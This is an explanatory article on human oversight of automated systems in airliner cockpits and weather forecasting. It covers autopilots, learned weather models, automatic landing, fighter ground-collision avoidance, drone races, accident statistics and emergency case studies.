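# Human oversight of automated systems that outperform people at flying aircraft and forecasting the weather

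## What do the machines do in a cockpit and a forecast office, and what is left to people?

Human oversight of automation means that a machine does a task people used to do while a person watches it, with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. The machine may follow fixed rules or have learned its behaviour from data. Airline flying and weather forecasting have both worked this way for decades. Computers steer an airliner for most of a normal flight and produce the numbers behind nearly every forecast, but pilots are still responsible for the flight and forecasters for the forecast. In some parts of both jobs, the machine is now usually more accurate than the person who has to correct it.

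### From take-off to landing

An airliner has two pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sets out their roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying controls the path of the aircraft. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation and intervenes if necessary. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next. The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on, and should hand the aircraft over to the other pilot before doing anything distracting.

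At the gate, the crew enter the route and the aircraft's weight into the flight management computer, which calculates a path through a series of named positions (waypoints) and a speed for each stretch. A typing error here affects what the other machines do later. Partly for this reason, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends "reasonableness checks", in which a pilot compares the computer's input or output with whatever else they know. For example, if the take-off speed looks far too low for a full aircraft, the crew should stop before they reach the runway.

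Pilots still do most of the take-off. On many aircraft, according to the pilots' magazine Air Facts, the pilot arms the autothrust (also called autothrottle) and pushes the thrust levers forward, and the system then moves them the rest of the way to take-off power. The pilot flying keeps the aircraft straight on the runway and raises the nose by hand. This may be starting to change. AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* describes software for the E195-E2 airliner that controls pitch and bank during take-off and the first part of the climb, while the pilots still steer on the ground. Embraer, the manufacturer, calls the approval a world first. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) reports that the only account so far was the company's own release of 30 November, which gave no date for entry into service.

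Shortly after take-off, typically at 100 feet or higher, the crew can engage the autopilot. It moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or the path from the flight management computer, while the autothrust sets engine power. Which of the two systems controls speed changes during the flight. In a typical climb, the autothrust holds climb power and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep the chosen speed. When the aircraft levels off, the autopilot uses the nose to hold altitude instead, so the autothrust takes over speed. Some of these changes happen without a pilot selecting them, and a pilot who misses one will be mistaken about which system is controlling what. A line of text on the main display, the flight mode annunciator, shows the current arrangement. The FAA describes it as the source for "who is doing what" and wants both pilots to keep track of it.

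In cruise, the autopilot holds altitude and track closely enough for aircraft to pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other. The pilots talk to air traffic control, check fuel against the plan, look at the weather ahead, and decide whether to go around a storm or whether to land early because a passenger is ill.

On the approach, the autopilot can follow radio beams from the runway. If the aircraft drifts above the beam, the pilot monitoring calls the deviation, the pilot flying answers "correcting", and the aircraft should return to the beam. An airline's procedures may require the pilot monitoring to take control and abandon the landing after two calls without a response. On most landings, a pilot disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. The pilot must disconnect it by a height that depends on how far the aircraft would sink if the autopilot failed. For an approach without vertical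 guidance, and an autopilot with no built-in protection against failures, the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) typically sets this height at 50 feet or twice the height lost in a failure test, whichever is greater. In fog, several autopilots working in parallel can land the aircraft.

Legal responsibility for an aircraft's flight path has changed much less than the technology. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), the FAA had traditionally certified autopilots as "conveniences" that reduce the crew's workload but do not relieve them of any responsibility for the flight path. More than two decades later, the FAA still placed that responsibility with the pilots "at all times" and warned airlines that policies dealing only with the use of automation can misplace it.

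### From observations to a public warning

A forecast begins with measurements. Satellites, weather balloons, ground stations, ships, buoys and airliners all supply them, but they leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, and every instrument has some error. A weather model needs a value for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere at one moment. Data assimilation is the step that produces this estimate of the present atmosphere. It starts from a short forecast made a few hours earlier, the "background", and pulls it towards the new measurements, more strongly where the measurements are more trustworthy. For a single temperature the textbook rule is:

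estimate = background + K × (measurement − background), where K = b² ÷ (b² + m²)

Here b is the typical error of the background and m is the typical error of the measurement. Suppose the background is 20°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 2°C. K is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the estimate is 20.4°C. Forecasting centres solve a version of this problem for many millions of values at once. Their problem is harder because errors in nearby places are usually related.

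The model run comes next, and there are now two kinds of model. Wallace Hogsett, science and operations officer at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), explains the difference in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, the "initial conditions", and solves the equations of the atmosphere to compute its future state. It does this in short time steps over a grid of points, which takes an enormous supercomputer. A learned weather model also starts from initial conditions, but predicts from relationships between variables that it learned in training, mostly from "reanalysis", a reconstruction of the world's past weather over several decades. Training takes a long time, but each forecast then takes far less computing than a physics-based run.

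Hogsett values the learned models partly because they make different kinds of error from physics-based models. He describes them as new, independent guidance, meaning model output that a forecaster consults before issuing a forecast. But they are only partly independent. Both kinds of model can go wrong together if they start from the same poor estimate of where a storm is, and the learned models are trained on reanalysis, a record of past weather that is itself made using physics-based models.

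A single run of a forecast model gives no indication of how far to trust it. Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasting centres produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, by running the model many times from slightly different starting states, often with small changes to the model as well. If 40 of 50 members bring a hurricane ashore in the same state, the crude estimate of the probability is 80 per cent. That estimate depends on the quality of the ensemble. If the members are too alike, the future looks more certain than it is. Because learned models run so quickly, Hogsett expects that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes to work with instead of dozens.

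Statistical correction then removes recurring errors. A model whose grid smooths out a narrow valley may consistently predict nights there that are 2°C too warm. Meteorologists compare years of its forecasts with measurements from the valley, fit an equation to the difference and apply it to each new forecast. This method is much less useful in rare situations, because there are few past cases to fit.

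Forecasters start making decisions only after most of the arithmetic is done. At the NHC, specialists compare the models with each other and with the latest observations. They settle on a track (the path of the storm's centre) and an intensity (its maximum sustained wind speed), and issue these as the official forecast. According to the National Weather Service interview, the NHC began using learned models in this process during the 2025 season, including one it developed with Google DeepMind. To turn the track into a warning, forecasters also judge which stretch of coast is in danger and from what (wind, rain or the sea), and explain this in words that a mayor or a family can act on.

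Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace human hurricane forecasters is "a resounding 'no'". He speaks for the institution that employs those forecasters, so his view is not neutral, and his claim that the official forecast beats every individual model needs checking against the hurricane results. It is easier to accept his point that somebody has to learn how each new model behaves and explain one coherent risk to the public.

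### What oversight requires

A person placed next to a machine can oversee it only if they can notice that something is wrong, know better than the machine what should happen instead, and act in time. The FAA describes much the same sequence for pilots, who must recognise a problem before they can intervene, and must then know which intervention fits.

A person's ability to intervene is the easiest part of oversight to build into a machine. The FAA's *Flight guidance system* (2022), the US rule on autopilots, requires manufacturers to give each pilot a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the autothrust, on the thrust levers. A forecaster can also override the machine, by issuing a different number.

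Noticing errors is harder, and whether anyone can keep it up for hours beside a machine that rarely fails is a separate question. The two jobs differ most in how easily a person can know better than the machine. A pilot can correct an autopilot without being able to fly more precisely than it does. If the aircraft is turning left and the route goes right, the instruments show the error, and ordinary skill is enough to fix it. A forecaster who doubts a model's storm track for Thursday has no instrument that shows Thursday's weather. They may see that the model has misplaced the storm this morning, which is good evidence against the track. Often, though, they have only their own judgement to set against a model that is more accurate on average.

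The time people have to respond differs just as sharply. To certify an autopilot, the manufacturer must show that a pilot can recover from its failures, and the FAA specifies how quickly the test pilot may respond. In climb, cruise and descent, recovery starts three seconds after the pilot recognises the failure. On the approach, the delay is one second. In the last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet, the FAA assumes no delay. At a common approach speed of 140 knots on a normal three-degree slope, an aircraft sinks about 12 feet a second, so from 80 feet it would reach the ground in six to seven seconds.

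These figures are assumptions for testing, not measurements of pilots on ordinary flights. They also count only the time after the crew recognizes a failure. A violent failure is obvious, but in a slow one the aircraft drifts gently off course, and the same guidance says that a sideways drift in cruise "may go unrecognized for a significant period of time" unless an alert sounds. A crew could take minutes to notice the drift before the three seconds assumed for its response begin.

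Forecasters usually have more time to make decisions than pilots do. The NHC issues a full set of forecasts for an active storm every six hours, with more frequent updates when land is under threat. A forecaster has time to consult several models and argue with a colleague, and can revise a poor forecast for day four in the next round. Tornado warnings are the exception, because forecasters have only minutes to issue a useful one. But a forecaster may also wait days to learn whether a change improved the forecast, and by then a city may have evacuated unnecessarily or stayed when it should have left.

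### What "outperforms people" can mean

The claim that a machine outperforms people can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Most published comparisons are about lower average error, meaning that over many cases the machine's forecast is closer to the actual weather, or the aircraft stays closer to its intended path. This is the easiest claim to test because every flight and every forecast adds a case.

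A machine that is more accurate than a person on average can still cause more disasters. Imagine 100 storm forecasts in which a person is always wrong by 70 kilometres, while a machine is wrong by 50 kilometres in 99 of them and by 1,000 kilometres in the last. The machine's average error is lower, at 59.5 kilometres, but it also produces the only forecast that sends people the wrong way. Another machine could be less accurate on average but never fail badly. Disasters are rare, so it takes a long time to see enough of them to compare people with machines. It is also hard to separate the two in the record. The accident rate of airliners reflects pilots and automation working together, and doesn't show how either would do alone.

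Doing the whole job is the most demanding of the three. It includes choosing the goal, noticing when the goal should change, handling cases nobody planned for and answering for the result. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on designing partnerships between people and AI, argues for keeping a person in charge, but accepts that human oversight does not always improve outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis. Its argument rests partly on accountability, because somebody has to weigh what a recommendation means in circumstances the machine was not built for.

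An autopilot can do well on average error without doing the whole job. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) lists flying a path "more accurately" where operations demand it as one purpose of such equipment, but excludes flight planning from its functions. The flight management computer fills part of that gap by calculating the path, but only to the destination the crew entered. If that airport closes while the aircraft is over the ocean, the autopilot will keep holding the old course precisely until a pilot chooses somewhere else to land.

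## Which parts of flying do machines do better than pilots?

An airliner can land itself in fog so thick that neither pilot would see the runway in time to land by hand. British European Airways made the first automatic touchdown with passengers in 1965, so this is one of the oldest tasks that machines do better than pilots. The evidence for later systems is more mixed, and ranges from a count of fighter pilots the systems have saved to the results of a few drone races.

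### Landing in fog

The aircraft follows two radio beams from the ground that make up the instrument landing system. The localiser marks the centreline of the runway, and the glide slope marks a descent of about three degrees to the touchdown zone. Each beam consists of two overlapping signals with different tones. On the correct path, the receiver picks up both tones at equal strength. If the aircraft drifts left, one tone becomes stronger, and the autopilot steers right until the tones match again.

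The glide slope is too unreliable close to the ground to finish the landing. For the last part the autopilot uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground directly below. At about 50 feet it begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent while the autothrust reduces power to idle. In a simple version of the calculation, the target sink rate shrinks with height:

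target sink rate = 2 + 10 × (height ÷ 50)

The aircraft is sinking at 12 feet per second when it enters the flare, 7 at a height of 25 feet, and 2 at touchdown. In a crosswind, the autopilot also uses the rudder to line the nose up with the runway. After touchdown, it keeps following the localiser along the centreline while automatic brakes slow the aircraft.

If a fault occurs at 30 feet in thick fog, the pilots have very little to steer by. They can't be the main safeguard, so engineers give the aircraft several autopilot channels. In a "fail-passive" system, two channels check each other, and if they disagree, the autopilot disconnects without jerking the aircraft off its path. The pilot then has to climb away, or land by hand if the runway is in sight. A "fail-operational" system can finish the landing after a fault. One such design has three channels and ignores any one that disagrees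 with the other two. Another has two self-checking autopilots, so if one drops out, the other carries on.

Crews flying with a fail-operational system use an "alert height", commonly 100 or 200 feet. If a channel fails above that height, they normally abandon the approach. If one fails below it, the remaining channels complete the landing, which takes roughly ten seconds from 100 feet. The pilots still decide whether to attempt the approach, and either of them can abandon it.

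Automatic landing works better than landing by hand in poor visibility, but worse in strong winds. Its wind limits are tighter. On the Airbus A320, the usual crosswind limit for an automatic landing is 20 knots, whereas test pilots have landed the aircraft by hand in crosswinds gusting to 38. Fog usually comes with light winds, so the limit seldom matters when crews most need the system.

Automatic landing also depends on the airport. Vehicles and other aircraft can distort the radio beams, so in low visibility air traffic controllers keep them further from the runway and leave larger gaps between arrivals. In 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically at Munich in weather good enough that controllers were not taking these precautions. An aircraft taking off ahead disturbed the localiser, and the 777 veered off the runway onto the grass. Nobody was hurt. The ground before the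 runway also has to be fairly even, because a radio altimeter passing over a ravine gives a misleading height for the flare.

Airlines rarely use automatic landing. Pilots commonly estimate that about one landing in a hundred is automatic, and some of those are practice in clear weather to keep crews and equipment qualified.

### Pulling up before a fighter hits the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The US Air Force first tried warning systems, but Amy Burns, who managed its collision-avoidance programme, told the magazine that six of them had left the accident rate unchanged. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who heard too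 many early warnings ignored them or switched the system off. Extra training did not prevent these crashes either, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner et al., 2012).

The Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system takes control of the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground. It uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead. The fan bends in the direction of a turn, and it becomes an octagon in a steep dive because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which leaves a simple side view of the ground ahead.

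It then calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). If any part of that path touches the ground profile, the system starts the recovery. It can therefore let a pilot continue an attack dive, even though the aircraft is heading straight for the ground, as long as the recovery path is clear.

To find out how long Auto GCAS could wait before acting, test pilots flew at the ground at many dive and bank angles. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers roughly 190 to 610 feet in that time. Before the system takes over, the pilot sees converging arrows on the display and hears a warning. The pilot can also pull harder than the system, and the first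 pilot it saved pulled 7 g. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the pilot can end the automatic recovery at any time.

Acting this late is the main way of limiting nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up when the pilot doesn't need help. Griffin and colleagues give three requirements, in descending order of importance: the system must not cause an accident, must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, and must prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the other two, the system stays inactive. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version, gives the example of an aircraft whose sensors may show the wrong orientation, so that an automatic pull-up could fly it into the ground.

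The published counts of lives saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to build the system. Still, it acts so late that few of these pilots could have recovered unaided, and at least one, a student who had lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, could not have tried. He came round as the aircraft was levelling its wings.

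The accident record is better evidence than the individual rescues. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had no crashes of this kind in the more than eight years since installation. That is the project's own claim, and it can only hold for aircraft that carry the system. But six sets of warnings had failed to change the accident rate, so better awareness of the danger can't easily explain the improvement. Auto GCAS doesn't protect an F-16 with its landing gear down, and it can't rescue one that no longer responds to its controls. After Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, lawmakers pressed for faster installation, but Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that a computer failure could have caused the crash.

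Moving the idea to light aircraft is harder, because they can't pull 5 g or climb steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's solution is to add a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn to the straight climb. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose judging such a system by a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (crashes it cannot prevent + crashes it tries and fails to prevent + crashes it causes) ÷ crashes without it

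Suppose 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system. With it, 20 crash in situations it was not designed for, 5 crash even though it intervenes, and 1 crashes because of it. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is 0.26. A ratio above 1 would mean the system caused more crashes than it prevented.

LeClair and colleagues reported few nuisance activations in 53 test flights with NASA software. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) found that the version it examined gave very strong protection but activated unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of flights, especially around airports. Pilots would probably switch off a system that behaved like that, so the fighter result does not yet carry over to light aircraft.

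### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots on board

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells Autoland, a system that lands a light aircraft in an emergency when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport by comparing distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. It finds the runway by satellite navigation, so it doesn't need the radio beams that guide an airliner in fog. According to King Air Magazine, more than 1,700 aircraft carry it.

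The first reported use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the system started by itself after a cabin pressure problem at 23,000 feet. The pilots were confused at first, but decided to leave it on and monitor it because conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely near Denver a little over half an hour after take-off.

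Denver7's early report, *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, said that the pilot had been incapacitated, while the FAA's statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) mentioned only lost communication with air traffic control. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reported that neither pilot was incapacitated. The flight therefore showed that the system can land a plane in a real emergency, but not that it flew better than the two pilots watching it could have.

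Autoland can be worth having even if it doesn't beat a healthy pilot, though, because it is built for emergencies in which the alternative is a passenger who has never flown. LeClair and colleagues point out that regulators can therefore accept less redundancy in an emergency system. An airline crew facing fog, by contrast, can fly to another airport, so an automatic landing has to be about as safe as doing that.

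### Drone races and dogfights

Racing is one of the few areas where people and machines have flown directly against each other. Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions around a course of seven gates, with results published in 2023. It learned to fly in a simulation of the course, while the champions had a week to practise on the real one. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. The win count is limited evidence that Swift was the better racer, because a racer with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five.

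Swift carried motion sensors, while the human pilots stood on the ground and saw only video from their drones. It also reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for a person. However, the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's, and the pilots could keep racing after a collision that would have ended Swift's race. In most of the races it lost, Swift hit a gate or the other drone.

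In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, at speeds of up to 96 kilometres an hour. It relied on a single forward-facing camera, which made its view closer to a human pilot's. A knockout has few races, so the result is weak evidence of who would win over a season, but it shows that a machine can beat champions outside its developers' own laboratory.

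AI programs have beaten pilots by a wider margin in air combat, but under less realistic conditions. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams fought each other in a simulator. The winner, from a company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Both sides flew simulated F-16s and could use only guns. The program always received its opponent's exact position, while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The program also gained much of its advantage from close-range, head-on shots. Air Force training rules forbid these shots because of the danger of collision, but no real aircraft could crash in the simulator.

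The Air Force has since tested AI software in real flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 test flights, including dogfights against a crewed F-16 in which the safety pilots did not have to take over. The Air Force did not say who won, so the tests are evidence that the software could fly safely close to another aircraft, but not that it fought better than a pilot.

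Later trials dealt with one of the simulator's unrealistic features by making the software work from what a sensor could detect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* describes AI software steering the X-62A towards crewed jets using live infrared data. Interception is only one part of a fight, and a combat pilot also has to identify the other aircraft and decide whether to shoot.

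### Do falling accident rates show that machines fly better?

Each generation of airliner has given more work to computers, and each has had fewer fatal accidents. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) gives these rates as ten-year averages:

| Generation | In service from | What it introduced | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (to about 1981) |
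| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 (to 2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Envelope protection limits what the pilot can command. For example, it prevents a stall when the pilot pulls back too hard.

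The drop from 2.45 to 0.04 is about 60-fold, but most of it comes from comparing different decades. Since 1981, engines have become more reliable, air traffic control has improved, and airlines have trained crews to speak up and question each other. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

Generations 3 and 4 make a fairer comparison, because both rates cover the ten years to 2025. Generation 4 aircraft still had less than a third of generation 3's fatal accident rate, but the two generations did not necessarily fly for the same airlines, on the same routes or with the same loads. For example, all three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft, but one was a collision with a military helicopter, which envelope protection would not have prevented. The other two involved cargo flights, one of which veered off the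 runway on landing and killed two people in a ground vehicle.

Airbus also has a stake in the answer, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025, and its choices about what to count affect the figures. It left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause. Including it would raise that generation's rate by between 0.005 and 0.01, which is noticeable but far too little to close the gap. Airbus also places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two crashes in which the MAX's flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down count against the older generation. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives a wider count from the airline association IATA, with 8 fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, compared with Airbus's 3 in 35.2 million.

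Accidents in which pilots lose control in flight give better evidence for the technology, because engineers introduced envelope protection to prevent them. Airbus puts the rate of fatal accidents of this kind 91 per cent lower in generation 4 than in generation 3, and its *Accident Rates* reports that generation 4 had none in the last decade. Better airports or air traffic control would probably not reduce this one type of accident so much. Part of the 91 per cent may still come from other improvements over time, because the generation 3 average goes back to the 1980s. A comparison of old and new aircraft at the same airline, on similar routes in the same years, would be a much better test.

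Even if envelope protection deserves all the credit, the crews on those flights also dealt with malfunctions, so the record doesn't show how the machine would do without a pilot.

### What the successful systems share

Machines are clearly better than pilots at landing without a view of the runway and at pulling a fighter away from the ground at the last moment. They have also beaten champion drone racers on a known course, though only in a small number of races. In air combat, their only clear win over a pilot was in a simulator, under rules that suited the program.

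In all of these tasks, engineers could define the goal before the flight as a measurement, such as distance from the centreline or clearance above the terrain. Sensors update that measurement many times a second, so the machine can correct a small error before it grows, and faster than a person could. Each task lasts seconds or minutes and is easy to repeat, so engineers can find faults by simulating the same landing or dive thousands of times.

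These advantages depend on accurate measurements. At Munich, the autopilot followed a distorted beam off the runway. Auto GCAS would not protect an aircraft from a hill missing from its map.

Auto GCAS is also the only one of these systems whose goals regularly conflict, because pulling up too early can ruin an attack and pulling up too late can kill the pilot. Its engineers settled that conflict years before any flight, by ranking the goals and setting a threshold of a fraction of a second for pulling up. Most of a captain's decisions, such as whether to land early for a sick passenger, are harder to settle in advance.

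## What do pilots contribute, and could an airliner fly safely with fewer of them?

Suppose a controller keeps an arriving airliner high for longer than planned. The pilots see that they will reach the runway too high and too fast, so they slow down early, lower the landing gear sooner than usual and land normally. Nobody investigates, because there was no accident. If the same crew had misjudged the descent and run off the end of the runway, investigators might have spent a year tracing their mistakes. Accident files therefore document pilots' mistakes well but miss most of the problems that pilots correct.

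### Does human error mean that removing people would help?

Analysts find human error in up to 80 per cent of airline accidents, but that figure comes from a small and unrepresentative set of flights, the ones that went wrong. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, the NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) therefore dispute its use as an argument for smaller crews or none. They point out that hardly anyone collects data on the correct judgements that pilots and controllers make every day.

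The 80 per cent figure is also a loose measure of blame. Most accidents have several causes, and a crew's mistake can count as human error even if the aircraft had already failed in a way its designers should have prevented. Designers and mechanics also make errors, and those would still happen if there were nobody in the cockpit.

Removing pilots would change the number of accidents in three ways:

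accidents without pilots = accidents now − accidents pilots cause + accidents pilots prevent that the new machine would not + accidents the new machine causes

Suppose pilots cause 80 out of 100 accidents and prevent another 500. A replacement that prevents 90 per cent of those 500 lets 50 happen. If it also causes 10, the total is 80, including the 20 that pilots didn't cause, down from 100. If it prevents only 80 per cent, 100 happen and the total rises to 130. The 100 and the 80 come from accident files, but whether the replacement is safer depends mostly on how many accidents pilots prevent and how many the replacement would prevent and cause.

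### What observers see on ordinary flights

The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) made the most useful attempt to fill that gap. The FAA and the industry set it up to study how crews control an aircraft's path with modern automation. Its 34 members used worldwide data from accidents, incidents and normal operations, and interviewed manufacturers, operators and training organisations, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2014).

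The data on normal operations came from safety audits in which a trained observer in a spare cockpit seat notes each problem that arises, each error the crew make and how they deal with both. On about 20 per cent of these flights, the crew had to manage an aircraft malfunction. Crews also cope with problems from outside the aircraft. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports the group's view that professional pilots routinely handle difficult changes to the flight path, although the hardest, such as a sudden new route from air traffic control, add a lot to their workload.

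Holbrook and colleagues compared how often crews manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Airliners made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, they did so on about 49 million flights.

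Pilots did not prevent 49 million accidents, because many malfunctions are minor and the flight would have ended safely if the crew had ignored them. To outweigh their errors, pilots would have to prevent 310 accidents in those 49 million malfunctions, or about one in 157,000. They probably prevent far more than that if the alternative is an empty cockpit in today's aircraft. If the alternative is a machine built to handle malfunctions, only the malfunctions it would mishandle count, and nobody has measured how many there would be.

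The audits are also limited because crews who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual, and because an observer can't see what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. Holbrook and colleagues also interviewed pilots and controllers and looked for signs of skilled adjustment in recorded flight data. Interviews add detail, but people aren't reliable judges of how much their own actions mattered. None of this work compared two-pilot crews with single pilots.

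### Three emergencies

Single emergencies can't supply a rate, but they do show what kind of work a replacement would have to do.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending short spikes of false data, including false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers were designed to ignore a sudden jump and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike arrived just as that period ended, they accepted it as real. They responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down hard, throwing unbelted passengers and crew into the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured.

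The autopilot had already disconnected. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, which had no effect at first, and then recovered the aircraft. False stall and overspeed warnings continued. The crew could not tell whether the aircraft would dive again, so they diverted to Learmonth airfield, where the captain landed by hand. Because the false commands were brief, the crew may have contributed most afterwards, by working out which indications to disbelieve and getting the injured to the ground.

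No machine on that aircraft could have replaced the pilots, because the computers were acting on the false data. Airbus later changed the software, and a modern A330 should ignore the same pattern of spikes. But Airbus engineers learned of the flaw from this flight, after the A330 and its sister model had flown about 28 million hours without it causing a dive. Pilots can help with faults that the designers did not foresee, but only if the computers let them intervene.

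US Airways flight 1549 makes a better case for automation. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took control from the first officer and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the checklist called for it, which kept the electrical supply and flight computers working normally. He judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike. All 155 people on board survived.

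US investigators later had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. The pilots succeeded in eight of fifteen attempts when they turned back immediately, but crashed in a further run when the investigators added a 35-second delay for the crew to understand the situation and choose. A computer that knew the winds and the aircraft's gliding performance could have compared the runways in about a second, and might have landed at LaGuardia with no damage beyond the engines. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists a system already in use on single-engined aircraft that helps a pilot reach an airport within gliding range after losing power. No such system was flying the A320 in 2009, and one that considered only airports could not have helped if every runway was out of reach. Sullenberger also had help from the A320's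 envelope protection, which stopped him from stalling as he held the nose up in the last seconds.

Qantas flight 32 required judgement for much longer. On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst shortly after leaving Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut through the wing, damaging fuel tanks, hydraulics and wiring. The computers produced dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure, and the crew spent most of an hour working through them. They decided not to transfer any more fuel because they doubted the damaged system could cope. They then tested how the aircraft handled before approaching the runway, and landed it about 50 tonnes overweight. Fuel was leaking near hot brakes and one engine would not shut down, but the captain kept the passengers on board until firefighters had made the area safer, and nobody was hurt.

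The autopilot of 2010 could hold the aircraft steady while the crew worked, but the crew had to enter the failures into a landing calculation themselves. It predicted that they would stop with only 100 metres of runway to spare. A newer aircraft could plausibly transfer the effects of a failure into that calculation automatically. Deciding that a fuel procedure no longer suited a wing full of holes is much harder to automate, because the procedure was written for a different kind of damage. Qantas 32 can't show whether two pilots, or one, could have managed, because five were in the cockpit that day, including two who were there to check the others.

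All three flights are famous partly because they ended well. Pilots have also crashed working aircraft, sometimes deliberately. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Some fighter jets now have a system that automatically pulls them away from the ground. A similar system might have saved the people on the A320 if the co-pilot had been unable to switch it off.

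### One pilot at the controls and one asleep

On many long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two, with one flying during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with one pilot from take-off to landing. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, and EASA published the results in June 2025.

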